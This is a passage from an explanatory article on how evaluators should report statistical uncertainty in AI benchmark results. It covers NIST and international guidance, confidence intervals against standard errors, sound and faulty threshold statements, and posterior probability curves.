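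The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 separates run variance from item variance. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and it warns that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, recommends that NIST also tell evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work unsupervised, so a report should say which use its threshold is for.

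In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its own guide for third-party evaluators. The guide still cites the initial draft of AI 800-2. It gives thorough advice on how to run a test, recommending that evaluators record the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings, run several trials per item, and use a power analysis to choose the number of items. But interpretation of results is outside its scope, and its advice on reporting uncertainty is a single sentence in a section on debugging. That sentence accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.

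The two guides agree on most of this, but they are not independent, because the network built its guide on AI 800-2. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also notes that an earlier list of shared practices reflected NIST's work. Neither guide's recommendation on uncertainty covers how to word a verdict. A result given as "85%, standard error 3.6 points" would satisfy both, but a reader could still take it as proof that accuracy exceeds 80%. NIST lists as an open question how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty.

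The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report the score on another. Its suggested starting point is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation, which could make a threshold claim harder to support. On a 100-item benchmark, this leaves 20 to 30 items for the score. An evaluator would need about 1,300 to 1,900 items in total to keep the 388 evaluation items that would give a model with 85% accuracy a good chance of passing an 80% threshold. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. For a threshold claim, it is better to work out the size of the evaluation set first and tune on the remaining items.

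The network also describes preregistration as best practice, and its definition includes reviewing draft reports before testers get access to the model. An evaluator could write the threshold statement in the draft report, leaving blanks for the score and the figures that depend on it. This fixes the method, the threshold and the wording before anyone knows which choice would look best.

Other NIST drafts add little on this point so far. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) makes the evaluation field optional in its base template for models, and the field's description does not mention uncertainty. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which NIST opened for comment in November, is about a different kind of evaluation.

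### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Besides the standard error in parentheses, Miller's suggested table gives the number of questions in each benchmark and, if the questions come in groups, the number of groups. To compare two models, Miller would add the difference between their scores, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the models' answers.

Reporting the number of right answers would also help. In Miller's invented example, one table gives a model's score on the coding test HumanEval as 87.7%, and the next gives it as 86.7%. Neither score is possible from a single run on the test's 164 questions, since 142, 143 and 144 right answers round to 86.6%, 87.2% and 87.8%. Printing the count would have made the error easy to spot.

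Standard errors work less well in charts. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) argues that readers treat an error bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, although a bar of one standard error either way does so only about 68% of the time. In the running example, the standard-error bar runs from 81.4% to 88.6%, entirely above the 80% threshold, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 77% to 91% and includes the threshold. A reader who approves any model whose standard-error bar is entirely above the threshold would approve a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% about 19% of the time.

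The interval within one standard error of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy about 68% of the time only if the test is large. NIST warns in its guidelines on measurement uncertainty that some readers automatically take one and two standard uncertainties to mean 68% and 95% confidence. On a 20-item test of a model with 95% accuracy, the one-standard-error interval contains the true value only 57% of the time. A small test therefore needs a Wilson or exact interval, with its confidence level printed beside it.

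Arawjo found that developers who publish error bars often don't label them clearly. Scale AI labels them a "range" on its leaderboard. Anthropic described some as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they show a standard error or an interval, or at what confidence level. The phrase "within problems" suggests that the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, but few readers would realise this. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found using 95% intervals as error bars, and its bars were so faint that they were hard to see.

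Arawjo would still print standard errors but not draw them as error bars, so this doesn't conflict with Miller's table. For a threshold claim, the 95% interval belongs in both the table and the chart, because readers can quickly compare it with the threshold.

Readers can also misread a 95% interval by treating everything inside it as possible and everything outside it as impossible. Arawjo suggests bars that are solid across the 95% interval and fade to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. In the running example, the bar would be solid from 77% to 91% and almost invisible at 70% and 93%. Arawjo bases this on experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars than from ordinary ones.

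### Four statements and their faulty versions

The table gives four ways to report the result of the running example, each with a faulty version that a hurried writer might produce.

| Type of statement | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | The model answered 85 of 100 items correctly. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy across the question bank is 77.8%, so the test does not show that accuracy exceeds 80%. | We are 95% confident that the model passes. |
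| Posterior probability | Under a uniform prior, the probability that the model's accuracy across the bank exceeds 80% is 0.88. If we instead count its predecessor's score of 75% as 20 items, the probability is 0.80. | The test shows an 88.1% chance that the model has the skill. |
| Prediction for a new test | Under a uniform prior, the same model has a 0.83 probability of getting at least 80 right on 100 new items from the bank. | The model has a 93% chance of passing again. |
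| Inconclusive result | The result is inconclusive, because the 95% interval of 77% to 91% includes the 80% threshold. If true accuracy is 85%, a one-sided test of 388 items at the 5% level would have an 82% chance of showing that it exceeds 80%. | The model did not significantly exceed 80%, so it lacks the skill. |

"We are 95% confident that the model passes" is wrong even if the reader knows that a confidence level describes a procedure. The 95% lower bound is below 80%, so the procedure does not support the claim. The exact bound reaches 80% only when the confidence level is lowered to 87%. "Passes" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the score, the true accuracy or the next test.

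Arawjo says that the difference between a confidence level and the probability that a particular interval contains the true value is largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That is reasonable for a long test and a broad prior, because the two numbers nearly agree. It is less reasonable when the reader has strong prior information, such as knowing that nine in ten of the models under test are weak. A writer who wants to state the probability of a claim should use a posterior and name the prior.

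The faulty version of the posterior statement leaves out the prior, so a reader with a different prior can't tell that the probability doesn't apply to them. It also replaces accuracy on a question bank with "the skill", which may require abilities that the questions don't test.

The 93% in the faulty prediction is correct only if true accuracy is exactly 85%. A prediction also has to include the size of the new test. With 20 new items, the probability of reaching 80% is 0.79.

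The last faulty version treats a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. In a safety report, this mistake could turn "we could not show that the model has this dangerous capability" into "the model does not have it". Only an upper bound below the threshold could support the second claim.

### Showing the result for every threshold

A report that covers several tests can put the main details in one table. This table extends Miller's format to three results, all with a threshold of 80%. The middle row shows the running example if its 100 items had come in 20 related groups, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group. The last row shows GPT-6 Astra's result on the computer tasks in OSWorld, with the 50 tasks treated as a random sample of similar ones.

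| Test | Items (groups) | Runs per item | Right answers | 95% interval | Probability that accuracy exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 (none) | 1 | 85 of 100 | 77–91% | 0.88 |
| Running example with related items | 100 (20) | 1 | 85 of 100 | 68–94% | About 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld | 50 (none) | 5 | 218 of 250 | 78–96% | 0.94 |

The probabilities use a flat prior, and the last one also uses the normal approximation. If the table gave only scores, the first two rows would be identical, and readers could not see that the 250 attempts in the last row came from just 50 tasks.

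The last column helps only readers who care about 80%. A buyer with a simple use for the model might accept 76%, and a hospital might require 90%. The evaluator can serve them all by plotting the posterior probability against the threshold. For 85 right out of 100 and a uniform prior, the plot looks like this:

```
Threshold   Probability that true accuracy is higher

   74%      ████████████████████████████████████████  0.99
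   76%      ███████████████████████████████████████   0.98
   78%      ██████████████████████████████████████    0.95
   80%      ███████████████████████████████████       0.88  <- set in advance
   82%      ██████████████████████████████            0.75
   84%      ██████████████████████                    0.56
   86%      ██████████████                            0.34
   88%      ██████                                    0.15
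   90%      ██                                        0.04
   92%                                                0.01
```

The buyer can see that the model almost certainly meets the 76% standard, and the hospital can see that it very probably falls short of 90%. The plot also shows that moving the threshold from 80% to 84% lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.56, which a report with a single verdict would not reveal.

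The curve is steeper for a larger test. For 17 right out of 20, the probability falls only from 0.91 at a threshold of 70% to 0.15 at 90%. For 85 out of 100, it falls from above 0.999 to 0.04 over the same range.

The evaluator can read the plot at several thresholds without correction, but should still mark the threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise a developer could pick 78% because the probability there is 0.95, and present it as the original threshold. A second curve with a more sceptical prior would show how much the probabilities depend on the prior.

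### Rounding and the uncertainty outside the number

The plot gives probabilities to two decimal places, and more would be false precision. The probability that accuracy exceeds 80% would be 0.82 with 84 right answers instead of 85, and 0.93 with 86. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior changes the probability by about 0.02. The third digit in "88.1%" is therefore arithmetically correct but not useful for judging the model. Very high probabilities should appear as "above 0.999", because rounding them to 1 suggests certainty.

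Rounding a bound, like rounding a score, can change the verdict. It is safer to compare the unrounded bound with the threshold, and to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up when printing them.

None of these numbers includes errors in the test itself. The report can say so in a few plain sentences:

> These figures account for the choice of questions and for luck in the model's answers, but not for mistakes in the answer key, questions that appeared in the model's training data, or differences between this question bank and customers' requests. Any questions in the training data would make the model look more accurate than it is. Better prompts or tools might raise its accuracy above what we measured.

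Saying whether each problem would raise or lower the measured accuracy is more useful than a general warning that benchmarks have limitations. Leaked questions can raise it, so they are the main worry if the report claims that a model is good enough to use. If the report claims instead that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the main worry is weak prompts, which can lower the measured accuracy.

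Sometimes the evaluator can put a rough number on such a problem. Suppose reviewers think the answer key could be wrong on up to three items. If three wrong answers were marked right, the model's real score is 82, and the probability that its accuracy exceeds 80% is 0.66. If three right answers were marked wrong, its real score is 88 and the probability is 0.98. The report can print the range 0.66 to 0.98 next to the 0.88. To show sensitivity to wording, the evaluator can repeat the test with a few rephrased prompts and print the lowest and highest scores. The Princeton researchers found that agents that coped well with technical faults often failed when someone rephrased a request.

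It is better to print the calculated probability of 0.88 unchanged and describe the other doubts beside it. If the writer lowered it to "about 0.8" to allow for those doubts, readers couldn't tell how much of the new figure came from the data and how much from the writer's judgement, and someone with better information about the answer key couldn't undo the adjustment.
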